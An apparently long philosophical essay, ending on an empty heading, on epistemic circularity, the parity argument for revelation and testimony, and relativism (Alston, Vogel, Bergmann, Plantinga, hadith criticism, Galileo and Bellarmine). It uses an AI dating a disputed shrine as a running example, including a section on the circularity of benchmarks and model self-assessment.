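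Alston was dissatisfied with his own result. According to Markus Lammenranta's entry on epistemic circularity in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he complained in 1993 that a crystal-ball gazer could say the same. If gazing is reliable, then the gazer can show that it is by using gazing to check its record. People who ask whether a source is reliable want to tell the sources they can trust from those they can't, and this argument can be made for both. Alston compared it to offering a stone instead of bread. Lynch and Silva report that he still held this view in 2006.

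He seems to take back what he granted earlier. Lammenranta removes the conflict by distinguishing two senses of "show". To show something in the epistemic sense, a person needs a good argument with justified premises, whether or not anyone accepts it, while the dialectical sense requires an argument that her audience takes to be sound. If perception is reliable, the track-record argument may show in the epistemic sense that it is. An audience that doubts perception will accept only the conditional claim that if perception is reliable, its record can show that it is.

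The first community could draw up its own list. Its scholars might take a hundred statements about the past from their scripture, confirm each with other passages they accept as revealed, and conclude that revelation is reliable. The second community would reject the list, but it could not do so for circularity alone, because the same kind of support for its own trust in perception is also circular.

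### Roxanne's fuel gauge

If Alston is right that a circular argument can justify its conclusion, it should be able to do so outside philosophy. In 2000 Jonathan Vogel published an example designed to show that it cannot. Roxanne drives a car with a reliable fuel gauge. In Titelbaum's statement of the case in *Tell Me You Love Me*, she has no justification for believing either that the gauge is reliable or that it is unreliable. Barnett (2013), in *What's the Matter with Epistemic Circularity?*, adds that she cannot see into the tank and does not remember whether she filled it recently.

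On the first day the gauge reads "full". Roxanne believes that the tank is full, notices that the gauge reads "full", and concludes that the gauge was right. On the second day it reads "¼", and she concludes that it was right again. After ten days she credits the gauge with a perfect record and infers that it is reliable.

Almost everyone agrees that Roxanne has learned nothing about her gauge. But a reliabilist, who holds that reliably formed beliefs are justified, seems committed to approving each step, because her eyes are reliable when she reads the dial, the gauge is reliable about the fuel, and induction is reliable when she generalises. Vogel calls the procedure bootstrapping and concludes that reliabilism is false.

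Roxanne's mistake is surprisingly hard to locate. Barnett points out that if she is justified in believing that the tank is full, and can see that the gauge reads "full", she can hardly remain undecided about whether the reading is correct. And if we grant her ten correct readings, it is hard to deny that they are evidence of the gauge's reliability. Barnett therefore places the mistake at the first step, arguing that her beliefs about the fuel were never justified because she had no prior justification for thinking the gauge reliable.

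*Epistemic Circularity and Transmission Failure* offers a different diagnosis, that justified premises do not always justify what follows from them. Barnett gives a common example. Someone sees that a wall is red, which implies that it is not a white wall under a red lamp. But she cannot rule out the lamp by citing the colour she sees, since a white wall under a red lamp would look the same to her. Barnett accepts that justification can fail in this way, but he doubts that this rescues the view that Roxanne was right about the fuel and wrong only about the gauge. On that view, she would have to believe that the gauge had made no errors while having no opinion about its reliability.

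Whichever diagnosis is correct, Roxanne's test has a practical defect. If the gauge had been stuck on "full", she would still have recorded ten correct readings, because she checked each reading only against itself. Lammenranta discusses theories that focus on this defect. They hold that a person knows something only if she would not have believed it if it had been false. A drawback of these theories is that they also exclude some ordinary knowledge gained by induction.

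The same test helps distinguish eyesight from the gauge. Lammenranta reports the philosopher Alvin Goldman's suggestion that if vision produced errors at random, people would notice, because what they saw would be full of contradictions. The goldfinch might look like a teapot a moment later. Checking perception by perception can therefore give an unfavourable result, unlike Roxanne's check of the gauge, but it would still miss an error that was the same every time.

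### Easy knowledge or no knowledge

Barnett's diagnosis suggests a rule that nobody should trust a source before having reason to think it reliable. Stewart Cohen showed in 2002 why philosophers find such a rule hard to accept and hard to reject. In his version, a source can give a person knowledge only if she knows the source is reliable.

Anyone who rejects the rule allows people to gain knowledge from a source first and then use that knowledge to establish the source's reliability. Roxanne did this, and it seems too easy. According to Steup's *Easy Knowledge, Circularity, and the Puzzle of Reliability Knowledge* (2019), the problem affects both reliabilism and dogmatic foundationalism, another view on which a perceptual experience can give someone knowledge even when she is in no position to know that the experience is reliable.

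Anyone who accepts the rule, and adds that knowledge of the source's reliability must come first, faces the ancient problem of the criterion. Lammenranta states it as two claims:

1. A person can know that a belief from source K is true only if she first knows that K is reliable.
2. She can know that K is reliable only if she first knows that some beliefs from K are true.

She might check K with a different source, but by the first claim she would have to check that source too. People have a limited number of sources, so she would eventually return to one she had already used, and if both claims are true, she knows nothing.

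Several philosophers have tried to avoid both outcomes. Some say that a person gains knowledge of goldfinches and knowledge of reliability at the same time, once her beliefs fit together well enough. James Van Cleve objects that she would go through the same steps as before, so the knowledge would be just as easy to get. The eighteenth-century philosopher Thomas Reid held that common sense tells people directly that their faculties are reliable. But if a guru's statements about other things cannot establish that he is reliable, his saying that he is reliable does no more to establish it. Crispin Wright proposes that people have an unearned entitlement to trust their sources. Lammenranta finds none of these answers satisfactory and concludes that the problem of the criterion is a genuine paradox.

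Bergmann, in *Externalist Responses to Skepticism*, is more willing to tolerate circularity because he finds the alternative, that knowledge is impossible, far less believable. He says that even an omniscient God would have to rely on his ways of knowing in order to know that they were reliable.

An AI arbiter would face the same choice. If it trusted no source until something else had verified that source, it could never date the shrine. If it trusted every source until there was reason for doubt, then revelation, and perhaps crystal balls, would qualify along with eyesight.

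### Whether doubt makes the difference

Bergmann thinks philosophers object to all circular support because they concentrate on cases where it is useless. In his view, doubt distinguishes those cases from harmless ones. Sosna's *Epistemic circularity and non-inferential justification* (2021) gives clear examples of the useless kind, such as testing an old thermometer by reading it or asking a suspected liar whether he is truthful.

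A person who believes that a source is unreliable, or doubts it enough to suspend judgement, has a defeater, a consideration that removes her justification for everything the source tells her. A circular argument cannot restore that justification, because its premises have lost their justification too. Bergmann calls this kind of circularity malignant. If she only considers the possibility that her eyes deceive her, as a student might in a philosophy class, without doubting them, the circularity is benign and the track-record argument can still support her belief that they are reliable. According to *Epistemic circularity squared?* (2006), another part of his defence is that people seldom have such doubts about their own faculties.

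In a dispute over standards, however, somebody usually does doubt the method. The second community doubts revelation, so on Bergmann's account a circular defence of the scripture is malignant for that community's members. The same defence could be benign for a member of the first community who has never doubted the scripture. Bergmann accepts consequences of this sort. He imagines a crystal-ball gazer whose beliefs are consistent, confirm one another and conflict with nothing she knows from elsewhere. An externalist may be unable to satisfy her using philosophy alone, but can still hold that her beliefs are unjustified because gazing is in fact unreliable.

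The first community is less well protected than this gazer. Its scripture conflicts with a measurement that its members can read with their own eyes, and they trust their eyes. The conflict gives them a reason for doubt even if they do not accept the whole empiricist standard, though they may think the reason is weak.

Roxanne's case is a difficulty for Bergmann. She does not doubt her gauge, and nobody is arguing with her about it, but she does not know whether it is reliable. If circular arguments fail only when used on doubters, hers should succeed. Lammenranta concludes that the fault cannot lie only in failing to persuade people or remove their doubts. Bootstrapping also seems to be a bad way of finding out the truth. He suspects that knowledge is more closely tied to the ability to answer challenges than most current epistemologists allow.

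Richard Fumerton goes further, declaring in a passage that Lammenranta quotes, "You cannot use perception to justify the reliability of perception!" He takes this as a strong reason to reject externalism. In his review of Bergmann's book *Justification Without Awareness*, Fumerton adds that a little philosophy can create the missing doubt. When he reflects that he cannot find out whether a belief of his came from a reliable source, that seems to him a reason against the belief. If so, circular support would stop working for the people who think hard about it. Bergmann replies that Fumerton's own theory has the same weakness, because it bases knowledge on direct acquaintance with facts, and a person can mistakenly think she has that acquaintance.

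Lynch and Silva describe a problem that arises when two people discover that each can defend a source in the same way. Susan forms beliefs as most people do. Sally has similar experiences but believes that she lives in a computer simulation, although she behaves as if she did not believe this. When they look at a lake, Susan believes there is a lake, and Sally believes there is only an experience of one. Susan realises that Sally could construct a track record as easily as Susan can. This troubles her, and she stops believing that perception is reliable.

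Lynch and Silva think that nobody could blame Susan for giving up the belief. But if her circular argument still justifies it, and she knows enough philosophy to see this, then she is declining to believe something that she rightly thinks she has justification to believe. They think this is always blameworthy. Since Susan cannot be both blameless and blameworthy, one of the assumptions must be false, and they suspect it is Alston's claim that circular arguments can justify beliefs. Someone who disagreed could say instead that Susan was wrong to give up the belief, or that people who are torn in this way deserve no blame.

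The objections from Roxanne's case seem stronger than Bergmann's attempt to explain the fault by doubt alone. They do not show that all circular support is worthless, and anyone who insisted that it was would have to explain how anybody knows anything. For someone assessing a particular method, it is more useful to ask whether the method could have failed the test if it were bad.

### Benchmarks and self-assessment

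Developers commonly test AI models with benchmarks, which are sets of questions with an answer key. Suppose a developer wants to show that its model has good standards for dating old buildings. It picks 1,000 buildings, takes the answer key from radiocarbon laboratories, and finds that the model, which relies on laboratory reports, gives the right date for 980 of them. The developer is making a track-record argument, using the model's correct answers as evidence that its standards are good. An answer counts as correct in this test if it agrees with the laboratory's date.

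The first community's scholars could write an answer key from their scripture, and a model that followed the scripture would do just as well on it. The heritage board couldn't tell from either score which standard is better. Using one key to compare the two standards would be worse, because every disagreement would be scored in favor of the standard used to write the key.

A simple calculation shows how misleading such a score can be. Suppose that each question has two possible answers, that the key is right with probability k, and that a model is right with probability a. If their mistakes are independent, the model's expected score is

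ak + (1 − a)(1 − k),

because the two agree when both are right and also when both are wrong. Take a key that is right 70 per cent of the time. A model that is right 90 per cent of the time would score about 66 per cent. A model that copied the key's method, mistakes included, would score 100 per cent while being right only 70 per cent of the time. The worse model would look far better.

The benchmark can still show whether the model applies its standard competently, for instance whether it misreads laboratory reports. That would be useful to someone who already accepts radiocarbon dating, but the first community would learn only how well the model follows a standard they dispute.

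Developers can also ask a model to assess itself, which can be circular in either of the two ways Barnett distinguishes. If the model marks its own earlier answers using the norms that produced them, it repeats Roxanne's bootstrapping. Barnett calls the other procedure self-verification, and it would involve asking the model directly whether its norms are reliable. In his example, Raymond visits an island where knights answer questions correctly, knaves answer incorrectly and fools answer at random. He asks a stranger, "Are you a knight?", and believes him when he says yes.

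A knave would also have answered yes, and so would half the fools. If all three types were equally common, the answer would raise the probability that the stranger is a knight from 33 to 40 per cent, and the probability that he is a knave by the same amount. Similarly, a model trained to prefer measurement to revelation would probably defend that preference by citing the successes of measurement, and a model trained to prefer revelation could cite fulfilled prophecies.

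The studies described earlier used models they were testing as judges. This was a milder kind of circularity, because the judges mainly classified answers and did not decide which standards of evidence are correct.

A model's statements about itself can be useful if people treat them critically. *Is Epistemic Circularity Bad?* contrasts believing that a witness is reliable merely because he says so, which is dogmatic, with using a rich body of his testimony to judge his reliability, which need not be viciously circular. The heritage board could test the AI much as a lawyer cross-examines a witness, by asking about 200 buildings, wording each question in several ways and looking for contradictions. If the AI gave two different dates for one wall, the board would know, without consulting any other source, that at least one was wrong. If the dates always matched, the board would learn less,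 because a model can make the same mistake every time.

### What independent checks add

Roxanne could have put a measuring stick into the tank. Its reading might have differed from the gauge's, so agreement would have been real evidence. Such evidence accumulates quickly. Suppose two dating methods each picked dates at random from the past 2,000 years. They would come within 50 years of each other about 5 per cent of the time, and the chance of their doing so for ten buildings in a row would be less than one in ten trillion.

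That calculation holds only if the methods are independent. Laboratories use tree rings of known age to convert carbon-14 measurements into calendar dates, so comparing the converted dates with those same rings would not test them. Comparing them with a dated inscription would be a better test.

Independent checks are especially hard to get for AI. A second model may have learned from many of the same texts as the first and may share its errors. Human raters are not fully independent either, since their preferences helped to shape the model. The heritage board would get a stronger test by asking the AI to date a hundred buildings before anyone excavated them, then comparing its answers with any inscriptions that excavators later found. Both communities could agree beforehand to accept the inscriptions as evidence, and neither the developer nor the model could control what the excavators found.

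Even this check would depend on somebody reading the inscriptions correctly, remembering the AI's answers and expecting past accuracy to continue. Nobody can test perception, memory and induction without using them. Since both communities trust all three, this limit does not affect their dispute.

Suppose excavators found an inscription that contradicted the scripture's date for a building. An empiricist would conclude that the scripture was wrong. A believer who ranked revelation above observation would conclude that the mason had carved the wrong year or that the excavators had misread it. More inscriptions might persuade a believer who gave observation some weight when it conflicted with scripture, but not one who gave it none.

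The AI's success with the hundred buildings also wouldn't settle the disagreement, because observation's good record doesn't by itself show that revelation is unreliable. The first community already trusts observation for most purposes, so the AI would need a separate argument for giving revelation no weight.

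## Whether revelation and tradition have the same standing as perception

The simplest defence of giving revelation no weight is that nobody can show revelation to be reliable without relying on revelation. But nobody can show perception to be reliable without relying on perception either, and several philosophers of religion have used this likeness to defend religious belief. Their reasoning, the parity argument, runs roughly as follows:

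1. Nobody can support a basic source of belief, such as perception, without epistemic circularity, that is, without premises that come from the source itself.
2. People are nonetheless entitled to trust perception.
3. So a source's lack of non-circular support is not enough reason to reject it.
4. So revelation's lack of non-circular support is not enough reason to reject revelation.

This conclusion removes one objection to revelation but gives no reason to trust it. It removes the same objection to crystal-ball gazing. Someone who wants to show that revelation deserves as much trust as perception must also argue that no difference between the two affects how much trust they deserve.

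Few philosophers dispute the first premise, although anyone who believed that Descartes had proved the senses reliable by reason alone would. Sceptics such as Sextus dispute the second. Most other critics can accept all four steps but dispute the added claim, because they think perception has some merit that revelation lacks and that this merit makes up for perception's lack of independent support.

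"Revelation" also covers two different situations. A prophet, or an ordinary believer at prayer, may seem to hear from God directly, which is something like perceiving. The members of the first community instead read in their scripture that the teacher built the shrine 1,200 years ago. They rely on the people who passed the message on, so their case depends on testimony as well.

### Alston on perceiving God

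William Alston gives the best-known defence of the likeness to perception. His *Perceiving God* (1986) concentrates on M-beliefs ("M" for manifestation), which are beliefs about what God is currently doing towards the believer, such as strengthening her or giving her a message. Alston argues that someone who seems to perceive God strengthening her is prima facie justified in believing that God is doing so, just as someone who seems to see a lake is prima facie justified in believing that there is one.

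Alston thinks that many objections to this view apply a double standard. A critic may say that sense experience is known to change with the objects in front of people, whereas nobody has shown that religious experience changes with anything God does. Alston replies that people discovered the first fact by using their senses. If the critic may use the senses to vindicate the senses, a believer may cite what she has learned from religious experience, including that God will let people experience his presence. He gives a similar answer to the objection from brain science. A neurologist might trace a religious experience entirely to events inside the skull, but she could do the same for the sight of a lake, and the lake would still be an earlier cause of that experience.

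Alston built these replies into a general theory in a 1991 book, also called *Perceiving God*, and summarised the theory in *Precis of Perceiving God* (Alston 1994). People form beliefs, and later criticise them, in socially learned ways that he calls doxastic practices. Alston argues that it is rational to take part in any socially established practice unless there is sufficient reason to think it unreliable. Nobody can sort reliable basic practices from unreliable ones without circularity, so he thinks it would be foolish to give up the established ones, even if doing so were possible.

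Every such practice includes checks that can override a particular belief. A Christian who believes that God has spoken to her can ask whether the message contradicts accepted doctrine and compare her experience with the long record of earlier ones. A practice can also support itself, as perception does through successful prediction. In *Religious Diversity and Perceptual Knowledge of God* (1988), Alston points out that such support has some value even though it is circular, because people who read tea leaves have no comparable success even by their own account. He says Christian practice supports itself through the spiritual development it promises, since participants often find that they achieve it.

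Alston also says that a basic practice could lose its standing if its results contradicted one another on a large scale, or contradicted those of a more firmly established practice. He believes that religious practices have repeatedly faced such contradictions and changed to remove them. Perception is surely the more firmly established practice in the shrine case, since the first community needs it even to read its scripture, so Alston's own rule seems to favour the laboratory's date.

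In the book he plays down conflicts of this kind, arguing that science investigates the natural world while religion discerns ultimate reality and guides people's dealings with it. The age of a wall is a question about the natural world. M-beliefs don't usually concern such things, though one could if God told somebody when the wall was built.

In *Practical and Epistemic Justification in Alston's Perceiving God*, Turri (2008) argues that the theory's central weakness is its step from what is sensible to do to what is likely to be true. Alston holds that people who judge it rational to take part in a practice are committed to judging it rational to regard the practice as reliable, because nobody can sensibly form beliefs in a certain way and refuse to count them as true. Turri replies that an observer can grant that people have overwhelming practical reasons to follow a practice and still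 doubt the beliefs it produces. Practices may survive because they comfort people or serve their interests. Turri's example is the belief of nineteenth-century slaveholders that black people were naturally inferior, which financial interest helped to sustain.

Turri also quotes Alston admitting that he has not shown it to be rational, in a sense tied to truth, to regard an established practice as reliable. That admission applies to both perception and religious experience, so it weakens the case for both and does not distinguish between them. A heritage board trying to date a wall therefore cannot treat a practice's age and popularity as evidence of when the wall was built.

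### What religious diversity costs

Alston considers religious diversity the most serious difficulty for his position. Nearly all adults form perceptual beliefs in much the same way, but each religion checks its members' experiences against its own scriptures and doctrines, and the resulting beliefs are often incompatible from one religion to another.

Alston compares disagreement among religions with a car accident that several witnesses describe differently. A witness who has no reason to think she saw it better than the others should lose confidence in her account. But the witnesses know what would settle the matter, such as who had a clear view or what further witnesses report. Religions have no such common procedure, so Alston concludes that a believer's failure to prove her own practice superior counts for much less than the witness's failure.

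To support this, Alston imagines cultures that see the world differently. One sees separate objects, another sees a single medium of varying density, and a third sees a flow of momentary events. Each has an equally successful physics. Alston thinks that a member of any of these cultures should "sit tight" with the practice that serves her well, and that a Christian, a Muslim or a Buddhist may do the same. He accepts that religious diversity should lower their confidence, but he sees no way to calculate by how much.

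The lack of a common procedure seems to make the problem worse. If five practices gave incompatible answers to a question, at most one answer could be right, and someone with no reason to favour any of them could give each no more than a 20 per cent chance. Karpov, who writes on philosophical theology, similarly argues that contradictory practices markedly reduce the probability that the beliefs each one produces are true. Willard (2001), in *Alston's epistemology of religious belief and the problem of religious diversity*, objects that an appeal to practical rationality makes the choice among practices arbitrary. Terence Penelhum, who commented on *Perceiving God* when it first appeared, agreed with Alston about the double standard but saw no grounds for refusing the same rights to Marxism, Freudianism and many kinds of secular humanism.

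Robert Adams (1994), in *Religious Disagreements and Doxastic Practices*, responds to religious diversity by arguing that perception is a misleading model for religion, which more closely resembles ethics and philosophy. When two people disagree about what they see, something has usually gone wrong with one of them, but two excellent philosophers can disagree while both do their work well. Adams thinks a believer can accept that other religions are in touch with something real without accepting any of their particular doctrines. But a practice with this limited sort of reliability does little to support its own doctrines either, and presumably even less to support the dates it gives for buildings.

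### Plantinga on belief without argument

Alvin Plantinga defends religious belief without relying on how well established a practice is. His *Is Belief in God Properly Basic?* (1981) calls a belief basic if a person does not hold it because of other beliefs. "I had breakfast this morning" is normally basic, because people remember breakfast rather than infer it. Many philosophers have allowed only a narrow class of beliefs to be properly basic. One influential rule requires that they be self-evident or that the person be unable to be mistaken about them, as with a belief about one's own present pain. Plantinga observes that this rule is neither self-evident nor immune to mistake, so anyone who accepts it without argument breaks it.

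He proposes that beliefs such as "God is speaking to me" can also be properly basic. The person who holds one has no argument for it, but something in her circumstances grounds it, perhaps a deep sense of being addressed while she reads the Bible. In the same way, seeming to remember breakfast grounds a belief about breakfast.

Plantinga later developed this into a theory of warrant, the quality that makes a true belief knowledge when the belief has enough of it. In *Son of Great Pumpkin?*, part of his book *Warranted Christian Belief*, a belief has warrant if it comes from faculties that are working properly, in a suitable environment, according to a design successfully aimed at truth. In his model, God has also given people a faculty for forming beliefs about him, which Plantinga, following Calvin, calls the *sensus divinitatis*. If the model is correct, belief in God can have warrant without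 any argument. If there is no God and the belief comes from wishful thinking, it presumably has none.

Plantinga argues that every plausible objection to the rationality of Christian belief depends on an objection to its truth, a point that *Rationality and public evidence* (Plantinga, 2001) restates. A critic who calls the belief irrational therefore has to argue that it is false, and cannot claim to have no idea whether it is true. Plantinga does not claim to prove that the model is correct.

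The most famous objection is that if belief in God can be properly basic, so can belief in the Great Pumpkin, who rises from the most sincere pumpkin patch every Halloween according to Linus, a boy in the comic strip *Peanuts*. Plantinga answers that rejecting one rule about basic beliefs does not commit anyone to accepting every belief as basic. Similarly, someone who rejects a bad definition of "meaningful" can still recognise "'Twas brillig, and the slithy toves" as nonsense.

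Plantinga thinks people should start from examples to find a better rule for which beliefs are properly basic. *Plantinga, Chisholm, Particularism, and Irony* (exapologist, 2014) quotes a passage in which he recommends collecting beliefs that are obviously properly basic in certain conditions, and others that obviously are not, and then testing proposed rules against them. But people will collect different examples. Plantinga accepts this and says Christians may include belief in God whether or not others agree. An empiricist may leave it out with the same confidence, so the method gives neither of them a reason the other has to recognise.

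Michael Martin revived the objection more carefully, arguing that if Plantinga is right, followers of voodoo could legitimately claim that their beliefs are properly basic. Plantinga replies in *Son of Great Pumpkin?* that this depends on what "legitimately" means. Such people might have done nothing wrong in believing as they do. But if the beliefs began in a mistake and parents taught them to their children, the children's beliefs would have no warrant, because people cannot pass on warrant they lack. Two people could therefore reason in exactly the same way, but only the one whose beliefs had a good origin would have warrant for them. Plantinga grants that other theistic religions, including Judaism and Islam, could probably defend themselves as he does.

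This is a serious answer to anyone who calls the first community irrational, but it does not help the heritage board. The scripture's date has warrant if God disclosed it and probably lacks warrant otherwise, so the board would still have to find out whether God disclosed it. The community also holds the date on the word of earlier generations, so by Plantinga's own principle its warrant depends on what the first of them knew.

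### Tradition as testimony

A tradition can carry ordinary testimony as well as revelation. The first people to pass down the account of the shrine could have watched the masons at work, so even an empiricist can take their report seriously.

David Hume's essay "Of Miracles" (1748), the classic case for caution about testimony, holds that people should trust testimony because, and only as far as, experience has shown that reports tend to match the facts. Hume argues that a miracle breaks a law of nature and that human experience counts uniformly against such events, so testimony can establish a miracle only if it would be more miraculous for the testimony to be false. Suppose the odds of a miracle are one to a million before anyone reports it, and the report is a thousand times more likely if the miracle happened than if it did not. The odds after the report are only one to a thousand.

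A believer can object to the starting odds. If she already thinks there is a God who wants to communicate with people, she will find it less improbable that he has done so. In any case, Hume's argument applies to the claim that a god revealed the date. It hardly affects the date itself, because there is nothing miraculous about somebody building a shrine 1,200 years ago.

C. A. J. Coady, in *Testimony* (1992), disputes Hume's view that trust in testimony rests on experience. If "experience" means what humanity as a whole has observed, Hume could have learned of it only through other people's reports. If it means what one person has observed, nobody has checked nearly enough reports to justify the trust everyone has in them. Most people, for example, have never traced the circulation of the blood or surveyed a coastline. Coady concludes that testimony is as fundamental a source of belief as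 perception or memory. Thomas Reid had thought so too. Alston's *Epistemic Circularity* repeats Reid's list of basic sources but omits testimony from the list that Alston himself finds plausible.

If Coady is right, parity holds much more clearly for testimony than for revelation, since the AI depends on testimony as heavily as the first community does. But his argument supports trusting what people say in general, and a long chain of transmission has a special weakness. Suppose that each of forty people in a single chain had a 99 per cent chance of repeating the date correctly, independently of the others. The chance that all forty did so would be

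0.99⁴⁰ ≈ 0.67.

If a report is passed down through 40 independent steps, each with a 95 per cent chance of preserving it accurately, the chance that it survives intact is about 13 per cent. With a 99.9 per cent chance at each step, it rises to about 96 per cent. The value of a tradition therefore depends greatly on how carefully its members pass it on at each step.

Muslim scholars developed an elaborate method for judging the reliability of hadiths, which are reports of what the Prophet Muhammad said or did. A hadith normally comes with an *isnad*, a list of the people who passed it on. Scholars compiled biographical dictionaries that recorded when these people lived, where they travelled, who they studied with and how good their memories were. They also compared the students of a single teacher. If one student kept reporting things that none of the others had heard, critics became suspicious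 of him, however pious he was.

In the thirteenth century Ibn al-Salah set out what became the standard conditions for a sound hadith. The chain of transmitters must be unbroken, every transmitter must be both upright and accurate, the report must not conflict with better-attested ones, and it must have no hidden defect. Scholars graded other reports as fair or weak and rejected some as forgeries. They most trusted reports passed on by so many separate people at every stage that the transmitters could hardly have conspired.

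Hadith criticism has real error checks, and many bad reports failed them. The checks use reasoning that an empiricist accepts, such as comparing dates and looking for independent confirmation. But Sunni critics generally presumed that the Prophet's companions, the first people in each chain of transmission, were honest. A forger who knew the rules could also attach an excellent chain to an invented report. The historian Joseph Schacht argued in 1950 that later jurists had extended many chains back to earlier authorities. Harald Motzki later compared the wording of reports across different chains and concluded that some reports were considerably older than Schacht had allowed.

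If the shrine's scholars had worked to a comparable standard, the AI would have to weigh their chain of transmission against the charcoal as historical evidence. It would need a specific reason to discount the chain, such as a missing link or a single transmitter through whom every version passed.

Most members of the first community have never examined the chain and trust their scholars instead. Linda Zagzebski defends this sort of trust in *Epistemic Authority* (2012). She argues that a person who tries conscientiously to reach the truth has to trust her own faculties, and that consistency then requires her to trust others who seem to have the same faculties and take the same care. If she judges that she will do better by believing what an authority believes than by working the matter out herself, the authority's belief replaces her own reasons on the question rather than being weighed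 with them. Zagzebski extends this to communities, arguing that a member may adopt her community's beliefs if she judges that the result will better survive her own careful reflection.

The same reasoning supports a member of the second community who trusts the laboratory without understanding carbon-14. It can therefore show that ordinary people on both sides are reasonable, but a board that belongs to neither community cannot use it to decide whom to believe. The tradition also remains open to some criticism, because someone who learns of the radiocarbon date may, on reflection, no longer judge that her scholars are the best guide to the age of a wall.

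### Four proposed differences from perception

When applied to direct revelation, the parity argument still needs the claim that revelation and perception don't differ in any important way. Critics most often propose four differences. If a believer could consistently reject one of them as a test, an AI that relied on it would only be restating the empiricist standard.

**Universality.** Everyone with working senses perceives, whereas only some people seem to perceive God. In *Perceiving God*, Alston replies that a source available to only a few people is not for that reason less likely to be reliable, since God might reveal himself only to those who meet certain moral conditions. He later added that few people practise theoretical science, which is nonetheless reasonably reliable. The comparison is imperfect, because people who cannot follow the physics can still see whether an eclipse happens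 when predicted. But Alston is right that universality in itself is no sign of truth, and a believer has little reason to accept it as a test. Universality still matters because both communities trust their eyes, so the AI can offer each of them reasons that begin from what people see.

Nobody can stop forming beliefs through the senses, but people join and leave religions. This difference does not show that perception is reliable, because being unable to give up a belief does not make it true. In one illusion, two equal lines with arrowheads pointing in opposite directions go on looking unequal to people who have just measured them. Unavoidability still matters to Alston's defense of accepting all basic belief-forming practices, which rests partly on the claim that abstaining from all of them is not a live option. A person can abstain from a religious practice and carry on living, so this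 reason for trusting perception does not extend to religious practice. A believer can accept that without being an empiricist. The point is of little use to the AI, though, because people can also live without scientific methods such as radiocarbon dating.

Independent observers can check one another's perceptual reports. If someone reports a morel, an edible mushroom, at a certain spot in a forest and several competent observers look and find none, there is strong reason to doubt her report. In *Perceiving God*, Alston concedes that religious experience allows no test of this kind. His explanation is that giving human beings so much control would be contrary to God's plans, and he calls it "epistemic chauvinism" to hold one practice to a standard that suits another.

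His explanation may excuse the lack of agreement, but it does not supply the evidence that agreement would have given. Believers also value such evidence. Hadith critics looked for separate chains of transmission, and Alston admits that he would be more confident if everyone who seemed to experience God told broadly the same story. So a believer has reason, by her own norms, to accept agreement as a test, at least as something that strengthens a claim.

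But the agreement has to be independent. Vahid (2018), in *Religious Diversity*, attributes much of the problem of diversity to the cognitive penetrability of religious experience, meaning that people's existing beliefs can shape what they experience. If a hundred pilgrims have all heard the story of the founding teacher before they sense his presence at the shrine, their agreement adds little evidence beyond the story itself. Archaeologists' expectations can also affect what they see in a trench, which is one reason to have charcoal dated by technicians who haven't been told what date to expect.

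When astronomers predict an eclipse wrongly, everyone can see that they were wrong. Alston replies that religious practice need not face this test, because its purpose is not prediction. His reply works for a belief such as "God forgives me", which implies nothing about what anyone will observe, but it works less well when a prophet makes a claim about events. Some scriptures recommend the test. According to Deuteronomy 18:22, a prophet whose word does not come true has not spoken for God. A believer who accepts that verse has a religious reason to let observation correct a claim to revelation.

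The shrine's date has observable consequences too. If the teacher built the wall 1,200 years ago, charcoal sealed in the original mortar should not come from a tree that was alive 500 years later. A believer may answer that God's word outranks any measurement, and she is consistent if she has always said so. But if she welcomed earlier excavations that confirmed her scripture, she has already treated observation as a test, and she would be inconsistent to reject it only when the result is unwelcome.

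Agreement and prediction therefore give the AI reasons that many believers could recognise for not letting a revealed date override a measurement. They do not yet show that revealed status deserves no weight at all, as the empiricist standard requires. Researchers could test this by taking fifty building dates that a tradition regards as revealed and fifty that it regards as ordinary recollection, and comparing both sets with dated inscriptions. If the revealed dates were no more accurate than the recollected ones, a believer who trusts inscriptions would have a reason of her own to stop giving them extra weight. If they were clearly more accurate, an empiricist would have to give them extra weight because of their record.

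## Epistemic relativism and the dispute between Galileo and Bellarmine

Comparing revealed dates with dated inscriptions could persuade only people who trust inscriptions. Epistemic relativists think every test of a standard has this limit. They hold that beliefs are justified only relative to a system of epistemic norms, and that no system is absolutely correct. An AI that accepted this could say that the shrine is 700 years old by empiricist norms and 1,200 years old by the first community's norms, but not that either set of norms is simply better.

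Much of the recent argument about relativism concerns an early seventeenth-century dispute between Galileo Galilei and Cardinal Robert Bellarmine, the leading theologian in Rome. They disagreed about whether astronomers could have good reason to believe that the Earth moves round the Sun.

### Rorty's example and the legend of the telescope

In 1610 Galileo began reporting what he saw through his telescope, including thousands of unknown stars, the moons of Jupiter and the phases of Venus. He thought these observations supported Nicolaus Copernicus, who had argued decades earlier that the Earth goes round the Sun. But several passages in the Bible describe the Sun as moving. In 1615 Bellarmine warned Galileo and his supporters against presenting the theory as literally true. The next year the Congregation of the Index, the Church body that judged books, suspended Copernicus's treatise pending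 corrections.

In *Philosophy and the Mirror of Nature* (1979), as MacFarlane recounts, the American philosopher Richard Rorty asked what determines that Scripture is not an excellent source of evidence about the heavens. People today would probably answer that the heavens belong to science and Scripture to religion. Rorty thought that people draw this distinction so sharply only because Galileo won the argument, so nobody in 1615 could have used that distinction to decide who was right. He suggested that the dispute was no different in kind from the political one between Alexander Kerensky and Vladimir Lenin in 1917.

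In *Fear of Knowledge* (2006), Boghossian criticised Rorty and repeated a famous but false story that Bellarmine refused to look through the telescope because he had a better source of evidence in Scripture. According to Vanrie and Van Dyck's *Boghossian, Bellarmine, and Galileo* (2021), Bellarmine did look, and he also asked the astronomers at the Jesuit college in Rome for their opinion. Even the history book that Boghossian cites mentions that Bellarmine looked. MacFarlane remarks that the true story is a better example, because Galileo and Bellarmine had the same evidence and still drew different conclusions.

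### The argument from circular justification

Boghossian attributes to Galileo the fundamental principles of Observation, Deduction and Induction. Observation concerns what people seem to see. By Deduction, a person justified in believing one thing is also justified in believing whatever it fairly obviously entails. By Induction, a person who has observed often enough that events of one kind follow events of another is prima facie justified in believing that they always will. On Boghossian's account, Bellarmine accepts all three principles and adds Revelation, which he applies to the heavens as well.

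Boghossian then sets out an argument that he thinks makes relativism attractive, although he rejects it himself. It can be put in six steps:

1. Galileo and Bellarmine have different fundamental principles.
2. Each can defend his principles only by using them. Galileo cannot support Observation without observing, and Bellarmine cannot support Revelation without citing the Bible.
3. A defence of this kind cannot show that one system is better than the other, since both sides can offer one.
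4. So neither man can arrive at a justified belief about which principles are absolutely correct.
5. If some principles were absolutely correct, people could arrive at justified beliefs about which ones they are.
6. So no principles are absolutely correct.

The parity argument also starts from circularity, but it only defends a believer's right to trust revelation. This argument relies on its fifth step to conclude that neither side's principles are correct absolutely. A sceptic could reject that step and say that correct principles exist but nobody can know what they are. Boghossian finds that position uninteresting because correct principles would be useless if nobody could identify them, so he attacks the fourth step, and then the first.

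### Boghossian's two replies

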